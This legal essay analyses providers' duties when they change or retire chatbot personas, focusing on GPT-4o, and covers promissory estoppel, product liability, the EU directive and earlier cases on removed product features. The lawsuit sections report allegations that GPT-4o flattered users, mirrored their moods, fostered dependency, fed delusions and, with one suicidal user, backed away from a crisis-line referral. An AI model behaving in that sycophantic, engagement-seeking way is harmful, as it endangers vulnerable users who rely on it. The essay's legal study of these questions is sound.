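American lawyers have considered companies that alter products their customers already have, but mostly physical devices. A connected product is a device or program that its maker can alter or disable over a network after sale. In *The Internet of Torts*, Crootof (2019) uses "remote interference" to mean altering or deactivating a customer's device by an over-the-air update. Lenders have immobilised cars this way within days of a missed payment, in some reported cases while the car was idling at an intersection. One company disabled a customer's garage-door opener because of a bad review on Amazon. Crootof does not want to stop companies from altering products altogether, because updates can also improve them. In 2018, Tesla used one to shorten the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet.

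She proposes that companies should owe users and bystanders a duty not to interfere remotely when this creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm or property damage. The standard of care would depend partly on the company's reasons for interfering. It would be higher for a blanket policy change made for the company's benefit, perhaps with a presumption of liability. It might be lower for a genuine attempt to comply with new regulations, or to serve users or the public.

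If courts extended this to personas, Luka could claim the lower standard for its response to the Italian order, at least for users in Italy. OpenAI would find it harder to claim that standard for retiring GPT-4o in February 2026, because it gave no safety reason. It is less clear which standard would apply to the removal in August 2025. Turley told Heath that it "definitely wasn't a cost thing", and a simpler choice of models benefits the company and most customers but disadvantages a minority.

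Crootof offers three legal forms for the duty. The most familiar is an implied warranty of reasonable interference, which would automatically be part of every sale, much as a warranty of habitability is part of most American residential leases. Courts tend to create implied warranties when one party depends on the other or has accepted the other's invitation to rely on its skill. Crootof's version would cover both goods and services, which would help chatbot users because warranty claims now often fail when a court decides that a product is mainly a service. She expects the benefit to be temporary, however, because companies would write weaker promises into their terms, and courts often let express warranties override implied ones.

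Her second proposal adds "interference defects" to the defects of manufacture, design and warning that product liability law already recognises. A product would have such a defect if remote interference made it inherently dangerous, for example by deactivating a critical service that someone relied on. The remedies could include specific performance, a court order to provide the service. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to order people to perform services, but Crootof points out that an app is much the same for every customer, so a company can easily supply it to one more. She thinks such an order would be less reasonable if the company were shutting down that part of its business. OpenAI could argue that it did this when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users could answer that the company was still running versions of the model for developers.

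Crootof also suggests that courts treat some companies as informal fiduciaries, for instance when people depend on a pacemaker or a fire alarm. For these products, she thinks a warning that the company may interfere would not be enough. A fiduciary's duty of loyalty might stop a company from degrading a device to increase its sales, and a court could award punitive damages for a breach. This proposal is the closest of the three to Lange's view because it starts from trust and vulnerability.

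None of these arguments covers an AI persona without further steps. Crootof is concerned with harm to bodies and property, and she contrasts the inconvenience of a deactivated Fitbit with a deactivated pacemaker, which may kill. A court would have to extend her rules from physical devices to a conversational service and accept grief or lost work as harm the duty covers. The user would also have to prove that the change caused the harm. The easiest case would be a user who relied on a companion through a suicidal crisis and suffered physical harm after the provider abruptly withdrew it. Even then, the provider might have withdrawn the persona because it was endangering other people in the same condition. Crootof describes her duty as "the mirror image" of a duty to update a product when new risks emerge, and a provider of companions could easily face both duties.

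### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues want legislators to go further than Crootof does. They compared Australia's online safety code, the companion laws of New York and California, and OpenAI's own safety measures, and found that all focus on particular harms, such as encouraging suicide. They propose an open-ended duty for companion providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They base this duty on a principle they find across many areas of law, that those who benefit from the reliance of less powerful people owe them something in return. They also cite Frei and Sparzynski, who base a similar fiduciary duty on what users can legitimately expect from a provider.

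Such a duty would cover how a provider changes a persona. Fraser and colleagues criticise companion companies for making major changes abruptly, and they describe the distress that followed OpenAI's attempts to tone down GPT-4o's emotional manner as "a secondary harm". But the duty would not give anyone a right to the old persona. Providers often choose a single model for everybody, and keeping a warm companion may be in one user's best interests when withdrawing it may be in another's.

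The proposal's breadth would also make it hard to enact. Companies would press for precise rules so they could predict their liability, and Fraser and colleagues think such pressure turned Britain's planned general duty for online platforms into a list of specific ones. They suggest that established legal ideas such as reasonableness could limit the proposed duty, but leave the details to later work.

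### What OpenAI promised about GPT-4o

Users do not need a new legal duty if OpenAI made a promise that a court would enforce. But its public statements were more guarded than those campaigning to save GPT-4o suggest.

| Date | Speaker | Words | What they committed OpenAI to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2025 | Altman, on Reddit | "will watch usage to determine how long to support it" | Restoring the model for Plus users, for no fixed period |
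| 12 August 2025 | Altman, on X | "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice" | Notice |
| Mid-August 2025 | Turley, in an interview | "I'd love to keep it around" | A warning before retirement; no date |
| 28 October 2025 | Altman, on a livestream | "We have no plans to sunset 4o" | Nothing definite |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI's retirement notice | "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when" | Clarity about changes |

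Willison copied out both of Altman's August posts, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the second in the same words. That post applied to every paid plan, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists as Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu. During the livestream *Built to benefit everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), which OpenAI dates to 28 October, a user asked for a permanent option to keep GPT-4o. Altman said there were "currently" no plans to retire it, but he declined to promise to keep it "till the heat death of the universe". He later answered "Yes" to a question about adults getting legacy models back, but the question is garbled in the transcript and he did not say for how long.

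Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if they gave nothing in return for it. California courts, in cases such as *Laks v. Coast Federal Savings* (1976), require a clear and unambiguous promise, actual reliance that was reasonable and foreseeable, and a resulting injury. The court can limit the remedy to what justice requires.

A claim that OpenAI promised to keep GPT-4o would probably fail because Altman expressly refused to go beyond "no plans", which is not a clear promise. Users who lost the model in August 2025 have an even weaker claim. A thread on OpenAI's forum about that removal is titled *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, but its opening post quotes no promise. One contributor recalls that OpenAI used to leave old models available for a while, which is evidence of a past practice rather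 than a promise.

The promise of plenty of notice is a better basis for a claim, because Altman made it without reservation and OpenAI then gave 15 days. "Plenty" is vague, but a vague promise can sometimes support a claim. In *Aceves v. U.S. Bank* (2011), a California appeals court let a homeowner sue over a bank's promise to negotiate a new loan, although nobody had settled the loan's terms. Turley also gave a standard for comparison, telling Heath that users would get a warning "just like we do in the API". OpenAI's current policy for developers sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. ChatGPT's subscribers therefore got about as much notice as developers using a preview model. That policy may be newer than Turley's remark, but developers did get three months' notice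 before losing chatgpt-4o-latest.

OpenAI could reply that users had six months' notice, starting in August. It said in its retirement announcement that it had restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to other models. But this explanation also helps users, because it shows that OpenAI knew people were relying on the model. And it is hard to see how subscribers could have known in October that a transition period was running out when Altman was telling them there were no plans to retire the model.

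Reliance and injury are harder to prove. One user wrote in the August forum thread, "I pay for Plus solely for GPT-4o," which shows why they subscribed but not that they stayed because of a later promise. A claimant would need evidence of a decision made after 12 August, such as starting a long project with GPT-4o instead of another company's model. Someone who kept subscribing until February paid about $120 for Plus or $1,200 for Pro, but had access to GPT-4o throughout.

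Short notice would harm users by forcing them to switch models in a hurry. The FTC complainants' estimates of the time needed to adapt to a new model range from 24 to 250 hours. The lowest fits easily into 15 days, but the highest would require almost 17 hours a day. A court that accepted such a claim would be more likely to award damages for part of that harm than to order OpenAI to bring the model back. OpenAI would also point to its written terms, because courts are reluctant to apply promissory estoppel where a contract already covers the subject.

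*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) involved a stronger promise than any OpenAI's executives made. A woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and she said a Yahoo employee personally assured her that the company would deal with them. Yahoo did nothing for about two months. A federal appeals court allowed her to pursue a claim based on that promise. OpenAI's executives were speaking to millions of people at once, and none of them committed to doing a particular thing by a particular date.

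### Careless performance of a voluntary undertaking

Barnes also argued that Yahoo had undertaken to help her and had done so carelessly. The court rejected that claim under a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence fits poorly when a provider alters its own model. Under the rule behind her claim, someone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the danger, or if the other person is harmed by relying on them. Crootof quotes the American Law Institute's explanation that reliance can lead people "to forgo other remedies or precautions". Her example is a driver who sued the maker of a glucose monitor, alleging that its alarm had failed to warn him before he passed out and crashed.

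It is hard to show that OpenAI undertook to protect anyone by keeping GPT-4o available. In the October livestream, Altman welcomed the comfort that people found in ChatGPT and said the company wanted to offer a service for personal connection, but that falls short of taking responsibility for users' safety. The rule also requires physical harm, which excludes most complaints about a lost persona. The FTC complainant whose psychiatrist had to adjust their medication comes closest, but they lost GPT-4o before Altman promised anything, and the promise didn't cover free users like them anyway. Under the rule, a volunteer can also usually stop helping if they take reasonable care not to leave the other person worse off than before, which for a chatbot might mean giving users enough warning to find other support.

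The rule fits OpenAI's safety measures better. Its routing of sensitive conversations, for example, was a service meant to protect people. A user physically harmed because OpenAI ran that system carelessly would have a stronger claim under this rule than one harmed by losing GPT-4o.

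## The case that providers must correct or withdraw a harmful persona

While some users campaigned to get GPT-4o back, other people were suing OpenAI for releasing it. The plaintiffs allege that the model's warmth, memory and agreeableness fed delusions and contributed to suicides. If the plaintiffs are right, a provider has a duty to its users to quickly make the kind of change that the campaigners resent.

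Most product cases involve something that failed to work as its maker intended. These plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o worked as intended and that the persona its maker designed was the defect. They blame its memory of the user, its caring tone and its habit of agreeing. Chinese users in the study by Yuan and colleagues recognised a lost companion by largely the same traits.

### What plaintiffs say GPT-4o's design did

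The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* that OpenAI had that same day published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. In its answer that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

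The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Four of the seven users, aged 17 to 48, died by suicide, according to Tech Justice Law Project (2025). All seven had started with ordinary tasks such as schoolwork, recipes or writing. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking, using persistent memory, imitated empathy and replies that affirmed whatever the user felt, and that earlier versions of ChatGPT lacked these features. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week to launch before Google's competing model. They say the company could detect and interrupt dangerous conversations but chose not to. According to Fortune (2025), the suits also accuse OpenAI of ignoring internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and manipulative.

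One of the seven cases concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises his parents' allegation that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. On their account, the danger arose when OpenAI replaced the model inside a product he already used.

Kristie Carrier's suit, filed on 11 June 2026, describes such changes in more detail. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* alleges that her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, began asking ChatGPT technical questions in November 2023. When Alice asked about suicidal thoughts in March 2024, before GPT-4o's release, ChatGPT urged her to call a helpline or talk to someone she trusted. GPT-4o became her default model that May and, by Carrier's account, also answered appropriately for the rest of the year.

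Carrier blames OpenAI's subsequent changes to the model. She alleges that updates in November 2024 and January 2025 led it to detect and mirror a user's mood, that another in April 2025 made it even more agreeable, and that improved memory then gave the impression of a companion who knew Alice personally. In Alice's last days, GPT-4o suggested a crisis line, dropped the idea when she objected, and agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous". She died by suicide on 2 July 2025. Carrier counts about 41 times in 18 months that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts, and alleges that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or alerted anyone who could help.

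The dates weaken part of this account. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and rolled it back within days. Carrier's main example of the new tone, a reply taking Alice's side against her girlfriend's mother, dates from 21 April, so that update cannot explain it. The update probably does not explain Alice's death either, which came two months after the rollback. Carrier therefore has to rely on GPT-4o's general design or on other updates, about which OpenAI published little. The conversations contain evidence for both sides. GPT-4o gave Alice a crisis number and told her it would not help her die, but it kept inviting her to stay and talk. A jury would have to decide whether the persona was a substantial factor in her death, given her existing illness and a painful quarrel with her partner.

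A later case suggests, if the allegations are true, that withdrawing GPT-4o did not remove the problem. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so his last conversations were presumably with a newer model. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) describes his family's claim that ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas unprompted and romanticised death.

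### What the plaintiffs want changed

Carrier asks for damages and a court order. The order would require OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm methods, refuse questions about those methods without exception, warn prominently about psychological dependency and submit to quarterly audits. None of these requirements would directly make the persona colder. A provider could meet most of them with filters and warnings, even though the complaint lists warmth and memory among the causes of death.

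Her lawyers go much further in one request, asking that OpenAI delete models, training data and derivatives built from conversations with Alice and other vulnerable users if the company obtained those conversations without appropriate safeguards. If a court found that the request covered GPT-4o, OpenAI could not satisfy both Carrier and the campaign to publish or preserve that model's weights. Publishing the weights would also leave OpenAI unable to fix copies of the model running on other people's computers.

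Both sides can draw arguments from California's law on design defects. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury can consider how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what drawbacks that design would have had for the product and its users.

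To show the drawbacks of Carrier's proposed design, OpenAI could call people who mourned GPT-4o as defence witnesses. One FTC complainant, for example, had used the model in rehabilitation and lost a real benefit when it disappeared. Carrier could answer that her design would take little away from such people, because they could keep a warm companion that stops when a conversation turns to suicide methods. That answer is weaker for users who value being able to talk about suicidal feelings without the chatbot cutting them off. Her design would also not help someone whose delusions grew out of months of the chatbot's agreement and never touched on self-harm.

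Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI cannot use that defense.

### The state attorneys general

At least ten American states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, and eight more (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) announced suits on 14 October. California followed in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

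The persona plays a smaller part in the states' suits than in the private ones. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the October complaints is that OpenAI falsely advertised its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users into depending on the product. Other allegations, such as bad tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes, have nothing to do with personality.

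The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) links ChatGPT's persona to users' dependency. It alleges that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data, and that its memory lets it simulate a personal connection that draws people into further use. Florida is suing under its statute on deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large.

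A state can win a deception claim without showing that a chatbot is a product. But the remedy may not require the company to change the persona, because a company can cure a misleading advertisement by changing the advertisement. A public nuisance claim has more potential to change the persona, since a court can order a defendant to end a dangerous condition. If a court decided that an engagement-seeking persona was such a condition, OpenAI would have to change it for everyone in the state, including people who like it.

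### Whether a chatbot is a product

The private plaintiffs do need to win that argument for their strict-liability claims. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that courts may follow or reject, defines products as tangible personal property and other things distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. It excludes services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article, says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service.

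The most favourable ruling for plaintiffs came in a case against Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas and expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

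A persona is hard to classify under Conway's distinction between an app's design and the words it produces. A missing age check is plainly part of the design. When a companion declares its love for a teenager, the complaint is about words, but the company's training made those words likely. Garcia's case will not determine where the line falls, because Conway ruled only on whether the claims could proceed if the alleged facts were true, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

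California judges had already disagreed on a similar question about social media. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge managing the state cases, rejected product liability claims against the platforms but allowed a negligence claim. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the parallel federal cases, examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some of the product claims. Her method would suit a chatbot, because a court could rule separately on memory, a crisis filter and the model's tone.

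The GPT-4o cases may produce the first clear ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them so that one judge could handle the stages before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, under Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal calls the product-or-service question a central one in the litigation and reports that OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service. No ruling on that question, settlement or trial date appears to have become public by early December.

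A federal court could reach the issue separately. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges in federal court that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A state case concerns his mother's death. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit until the state proceedings finish, a ruling that decided only which court should go first (Daily Journal, 2026).

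Losing this argument would not end the suits, because the plaintiffs also allege negligence, and a company that supplies a service must still take reasonable care. The plaintiffs would then have to prove what OpenAI knew and what a careful company would have done about it, so the case would focus mainly on OpenAI's conduct after release.

### Duties after a product is sold

A post-sale duty is a seller's legal duty to warn about, repair or recall a product after it has left the shop. Section 10 of the Restatement deals with warnings. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to give a warning that a reasonable seller would have given, and a reasonable seller gives one when four conditions hold:

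- It knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know of the risk.
- It can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The maker of a 20-year-old lathe may fail the middle two conditions because it doesn't know who owns the machine now. A chatbot provider can identify its users by their accounts and message them within minutes, but they may be unable to act on the warning. Someone who has come to believe a delusion with the chatbot's help may dismiss a notice that the chatbot encourages delusions, and then only a change to the product will protect them.

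Section 11 makes such a duty much harder to establish. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts unreasonably after a government directive specifically requires a recall or after it has started one voluntarily. The Restatement argues that manufacturers would face incalculable costs if each safety improvement could oblige them to recall everything they had sold before. Under this rule, OpenAI had no duty to roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025, but once it began, it had to do so with reasonable care.

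California law protects sellers less, which matters for the coordinated cases. The state's standard jury instructions allow a negligence claim against a manufacturer that learned of a danger after the sale and did not recall or retrofit the product when a reasonable manufacturer would have.

It is also doubtful that section 11 fits chatbot providers, because it assumes that the seller has parted with the product, as a car maker has. OpenAI generates each reply on its own computers, so a plaintiff could argue that it supplies the product again every day. On that argument, a provider that discovers a dangerous persona in May and still runs it in June would be distributing a product it knows to be defective, not just failing to recall one, and the ordinary rules on design would apply.

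Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, anticipated much of this in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014), which is mainly about connected and automated cars. Smith argues that sellers' obligations could expand considerably, both at the time of sale and afterwards, as they gain information about, access to and control over their products and the people who use them. Information makes more injuries foreseeable, access makes warnings inexpensive, and control makes repairs inexpensive. A seller that can repair every unit remotely can't easily object to the cost of retrieving them, which removes much of the reason for limiting recalls.

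Chatbot providers have closer contact with their users than car makers do. Carrier alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message for risk as it arrived. If so, the company had information about one woman's state of mind as well as about a general hazard. That information gives more direct support to a duty to intervene in her conversations than to a duty to change the persona for hundreds of millions of other users. The second duty requires evidence that the persona endangers many users, such as test results or a pattern of complaints.

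Smith was predicting how courts might extend existing doctrines, and no court appears to have applied the argument to a chatbot's personality. The argument also supports users who depend on an old persona, because the control that lets a provider easily correct a harmful persona also lets it easily keep an old one for them.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European legislators have written a version of Smith's argument into law. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them.

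| Article | Rule | What it means for a persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | Older models generally stay under the 1985 rules |
| 4 | Counts software as a product; a manufacturer keeps control while it can supply updates | A hosted chatbot stays under its provider's control |
| 6 | Covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Ordinary sadness or disappointment is not enough |
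| 7 | Calls a product defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires | Courts may consider foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning |
| 10 | Lets courts presume a defect or causation in some technically complex cases | Users need not always explain the inside of a model |
| 11 | Removes a defence for defects due to updates, or to missing safety updates, within the manufacturer's control | Providers answer for what they change and for what they leave alone |
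| 15 | Forbids contracts to limit or exclude this liability | A $100 cap in the terms has no effect on these claims |

Under the directive's preamble, AI systems are software however they are supplied, so a chatbot that people use through the cloud is a product. California's courts are still considering that question. Information as such is not a product, which may let providers argue that a claim is really about the content of a reply. That argument seems weaker under the directive than in America, because the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. When a companion app runs on another company's model, the model's developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

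Article 11 is the provision that most helps people harmed by a persona. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the cause of the defect was within its control and was either software, including an update, or "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". Suppose a provider retrains a safe companion in 2027, the new version encourages a user's paranoia, and a psychiatrist diagnoses the user with a psychotic illness. The provider could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe. It also could not use that defence if a change in how people used the persona had made it dangerous, and the provider could have corrected it but did not.

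As its preamble states, the directive does not directly order anyone to issue updates, but it makes manufacturers liable for injuries that follow from a missing one. A provider can avoid further liability by repairing the persona or withdrawing it, and the directive does not favour repair or require notice to users. But Article 11 refers to updates *necessary* for safety, so if a filter would have prevented the injury, a provider cannot say that the directive obliged it to replace the whole personality.

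Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better product or update comes out later. The release of a safer successor to GPT-4o would not by itself show that GPT-4o was defective, although internal tests comparing the two might. Providers also have a defence under Article 11 if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while they controlled the product, unless a member state has excluded that defence. It has been hard to use for sycophancy since OpenAI published its account of the April 2025 update.

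The start date will cause disputes, because ChatGPT has been on the market since 2022 and changes constantly. The new rules should cover a model first released in 2027 but not GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Retraining an old model after the start date could bring it under the rules, because under the preamble a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied when it is modified. Unless product-safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. An update that makes an old persona more manipulative could therefore bring it under the new law, but one that only makes it milder probably would not.

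### Where the three views part

People who want providers to be free to change their products, people who think reliance creates duties and people who want harmful personas corrected could agree on most of these facts and still disagree on five points. The first is whether the provider promised a persona that would last, fair warning of its end, or only access to a service that keeps changing. The second is how much harm a change does, and so how much danger justifies imposing a change on users who were doing well. The third, a technical question, is whether safety requires changing the persona at all, when a filter or a referral to a crisis line might be enough. The fourth is the risk of delay, because a provider that fears lawsuits from attached users might hold back a repair that others urgently need. The fifth is which safeguards suffice, such as notice, temporary legacy access or a copy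 of the companion's history, and whether a provider that offers them owes its users anything more.

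## Rulings on features removed from connected products

American law has no general rule that a product must keep the features it had when it was sold. Customers who lose a feature have to rely on laws about warranties, advertising and unfair business practices. They have done so against the makers of a games console and a video game, and federal regulators have investigated the maker of a home hub. All three companies used updates or servers to keep control of their products after selling them, as chatbot providers do. The disputes therefore give some idea of what a user could claim for a lost persona, although a console's features are much easier to list than a personality's.

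### Sony and the PlayStation 3

Sony promoted the PlayStation 3 as a games console that could also work as a computer. It advertised Other OS, which let owners run a different operating system, and the PlayStation Network, which gave them access to Sony's online services. In 2010 Sony released an update that disabled Other OS. According to the Northern District of California's *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2011), Sony's ostensible aim was to improve security or protect its intellectual property, but the plaintiffs alleged that its real aim was to save money. Owners could decline the update, but then they lost access to the PlayStation Network.

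Judge Richard Seeborg, who has since handled the Soelberg estate's federal suit against OpenAI, dismissed the PS3 owners' class action against Sony. They appealed, and in January 2014 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel revived six of their 15 claims. The table is based on that decision, *In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation* (2014).

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | Failed | No statement promised both features for ten years |
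| Implied warranties (two claims) | Failed | Having both features was not an ordinary purpose of a console, and Sony had no reason to know of a special one |
| Federal warranty statute | Failed | No written promise covered a set period |
| Misdescribing the product's features or quality (two claims) | Revived | Owners relied on Sony's descriptions and paid more |
| Misrepresentation with intent to defraud | Failed | Owners alleged that Sony could remove the feature, not that it would |
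| Unconscionable terms | Failed | Owners barely argued it, and no agreement promised both features |
| False advertising; fraudulent and unlawful business practices (three claims) | Revived | Sony's statements were likely to deceive the public |
| Unfair business practices | Revived | Owners paid extra and could not reasonably avoid the loss |
| Federal computer-hacking statute | Failed | Owners installed the update themselves |
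| Conversion (taking another's property) | Failed | Owners did not argue it on appeal |
| Unjust enrichment | Failed | Other legal remedies were adequate |

The lawyers EEJournal consulted treated removing features as a contract question, but the PlayStation owners lost their warranty claims. They cited Sony's promotional statements, including one about a ten-year lifespan. The judges held that the ten years applied to the console itself and that none of the statements promised both features for that long. Sony's terms also warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality", and its hardware warranty lasted only one year.

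The same promotional statements were enough to support the advertising claims. Under California's consumer statutes, the main question is whether the public was likely to be deceived, so buyers do not have to identify an exact promise or, for most of these claims, prove intent to mislead. The owners said they had read Sony's website, articles and the box before buying, and had paid more because they expected both features. The judges accepted this extra payment as a financial loss. Sony's warning about lost functionality had helped the company against the warranty claim but did not stop the advertising claims.

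An implied warranty covers a product's ordinary purposes, and the owners had weakened their case by alleging that Sony used the two features to distinguish its console from the Wii and the Xbox. Users of a companion app might do better, because affectionate conversation is such an app's ordinary purpose. They would still have to persuade a court to apply a warranty for goods to something that looks like a service. The California statute on misdescribed products avoids that problem because it covers both goods and services.

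The PlayStation owners failed on intent because they alleged only that Sony believed it had the right to remove the feature, not that it was already planning to do so while advertising it. Chatbot users could make that stronger allegation if emails showed that a company was advertising a persona after scheduling its removal.

The Ninth Circuit decided only whether the claims could proceed if the allegations were true, and it marked its ruling as not precedent. For that purpose, it accepted that no benefit to consumers outweighed the loss, even though Sony had cited security. A chatbot provider that called a change a safety update might likewise need evidence of the benefit to end a lawsuit. The PlayStation owners took more than three years to reach this stage, and the ruling itself awarded them no money.

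### The FTC and the Revolv hub

The judges tested Sony's conduct for unfairness in much the same way as the FTC does. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Debevoise's *Software Tethering of Consumer Products* (2024), a law firm's briefing, sets out a test for each:

- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.
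- A practice is deceptive if it involves a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It is material if it is likely to affect their decision to buy.

In 2016, FTC staff considered the disabling of the Revolv hub. Revolv had begun selling the $299 hub in about September 2013. It let people control their lights, locks and thermostats from one app, and it depended on Revolv's cloud service. Nest Labs bought the company in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept the service running. In late February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May, though the FTC gives 19 June as the shutdown date. *FTC's Revolv investigation*, a blog post on perzanow.ski, notes that Revolv had sold the hub with a "lifetime subscription". Nest first said it would deal with complaints case by case, but within a couple of weeks it was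 offering full refunds.

Nest's shutdown of the Revolv hub fits the test for unfairness well. Owners suffered a substantial injury because they had paid $299 for a device that would no longer do anything. They could not have avoided this by reading reviews or looking after the hub, because the decision was made later by a company that did not yet own Revolv when many of them bought it. Nest would save the cost of running the service, but that did little for the people who lost their hubs. FTC staff (2016) wrote to Nest that reasonable consumers would not expect the company to make the hubs unusable, and that doing so would cause "unjustified, substantial consumer injury".

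The shutdown has been compared with a 1980s case about Orkin, a pest-control company. Orkin had given customers a "lifetime" guarantee for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee. The FTC held that this was unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. The precedent may help someone who bought Replika's lifetime plan.

FTC staff did not separately accuse Nest of deception, but they could have made a case for it. "Lifetime subscription" is the kind of phrase that affects a decision to buy, and an ordinary buyer would probably take it to mean at least three years. Revolv may have been sincere when it sold the hub, but the test is whether buyers were likely to be misled. Debevoise lists failure to perform promised services among the practices that the FTC has treated as deceptive. A buyer could also complain of an omission if Revolv had not made clear that the hub would be useless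 without its servers.

Staff nevertheless closed the investigation in July 2016. They cited the limited number of hubs sold, confidential information from Nest, and Nest's full refunds, which it had announced on its website, in the app and by email. They added that the decision was not a finding that Nest had obeyed the law. CDIA (2021) quotes a later FTC explanation that closing letters do not bind the Commission, and that staff may close a case even when they are concerned that a company broke the law. Jessica Rich, who headed consumer protection at the agency, thought the problem was wider than Revolv, and her *What happens when the sun sets on a smart product?* describes "serious issues" when products unexpectedly stop working because of a seller's unilateral decision.

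Retiring one of a chatbot's models causes much less harm under this test, because subscribers keep a working service and can stop paying for it. A companion service that closed soon after selling annual plans would look more like the Revolv case. A genuine safety update also has a benefit to weigh against the loss, whereas Nest offered owners only a refund for their hubs.

### Ubisoft and The Crew

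In March 2024, Ubisoft shut down the servers that its ten-year-old racing game The Crew needed to run, according to OpenClassActions' *Ubisoft The Crew Class Action Settlement 2026*, and nobody could play the game any more. When players in California sued, Ubisoft argued that they had no reason to think they owned the game. PCGamesInsider's *Ubisoft lawyers say players never owned The Crew* quotes Ubisoft's lawyers as saying that the company had followed a notice period printed on the packaging.

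According to the official notice to players in the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Cassell, et al. v. Ubisoft, Inc*, three players alleged that Ubisoft had misled buyers into thinking they were getting ownership rights rather than a limited licence. One of them also alleged that the game's shutdown had made players' in-game currency expire, in breach of a federal statute on electronic payments. Ubisoft denied both claims and agreed to settle without admitting liability, so the court did not decide whether Ubisoft had the right to close the game.

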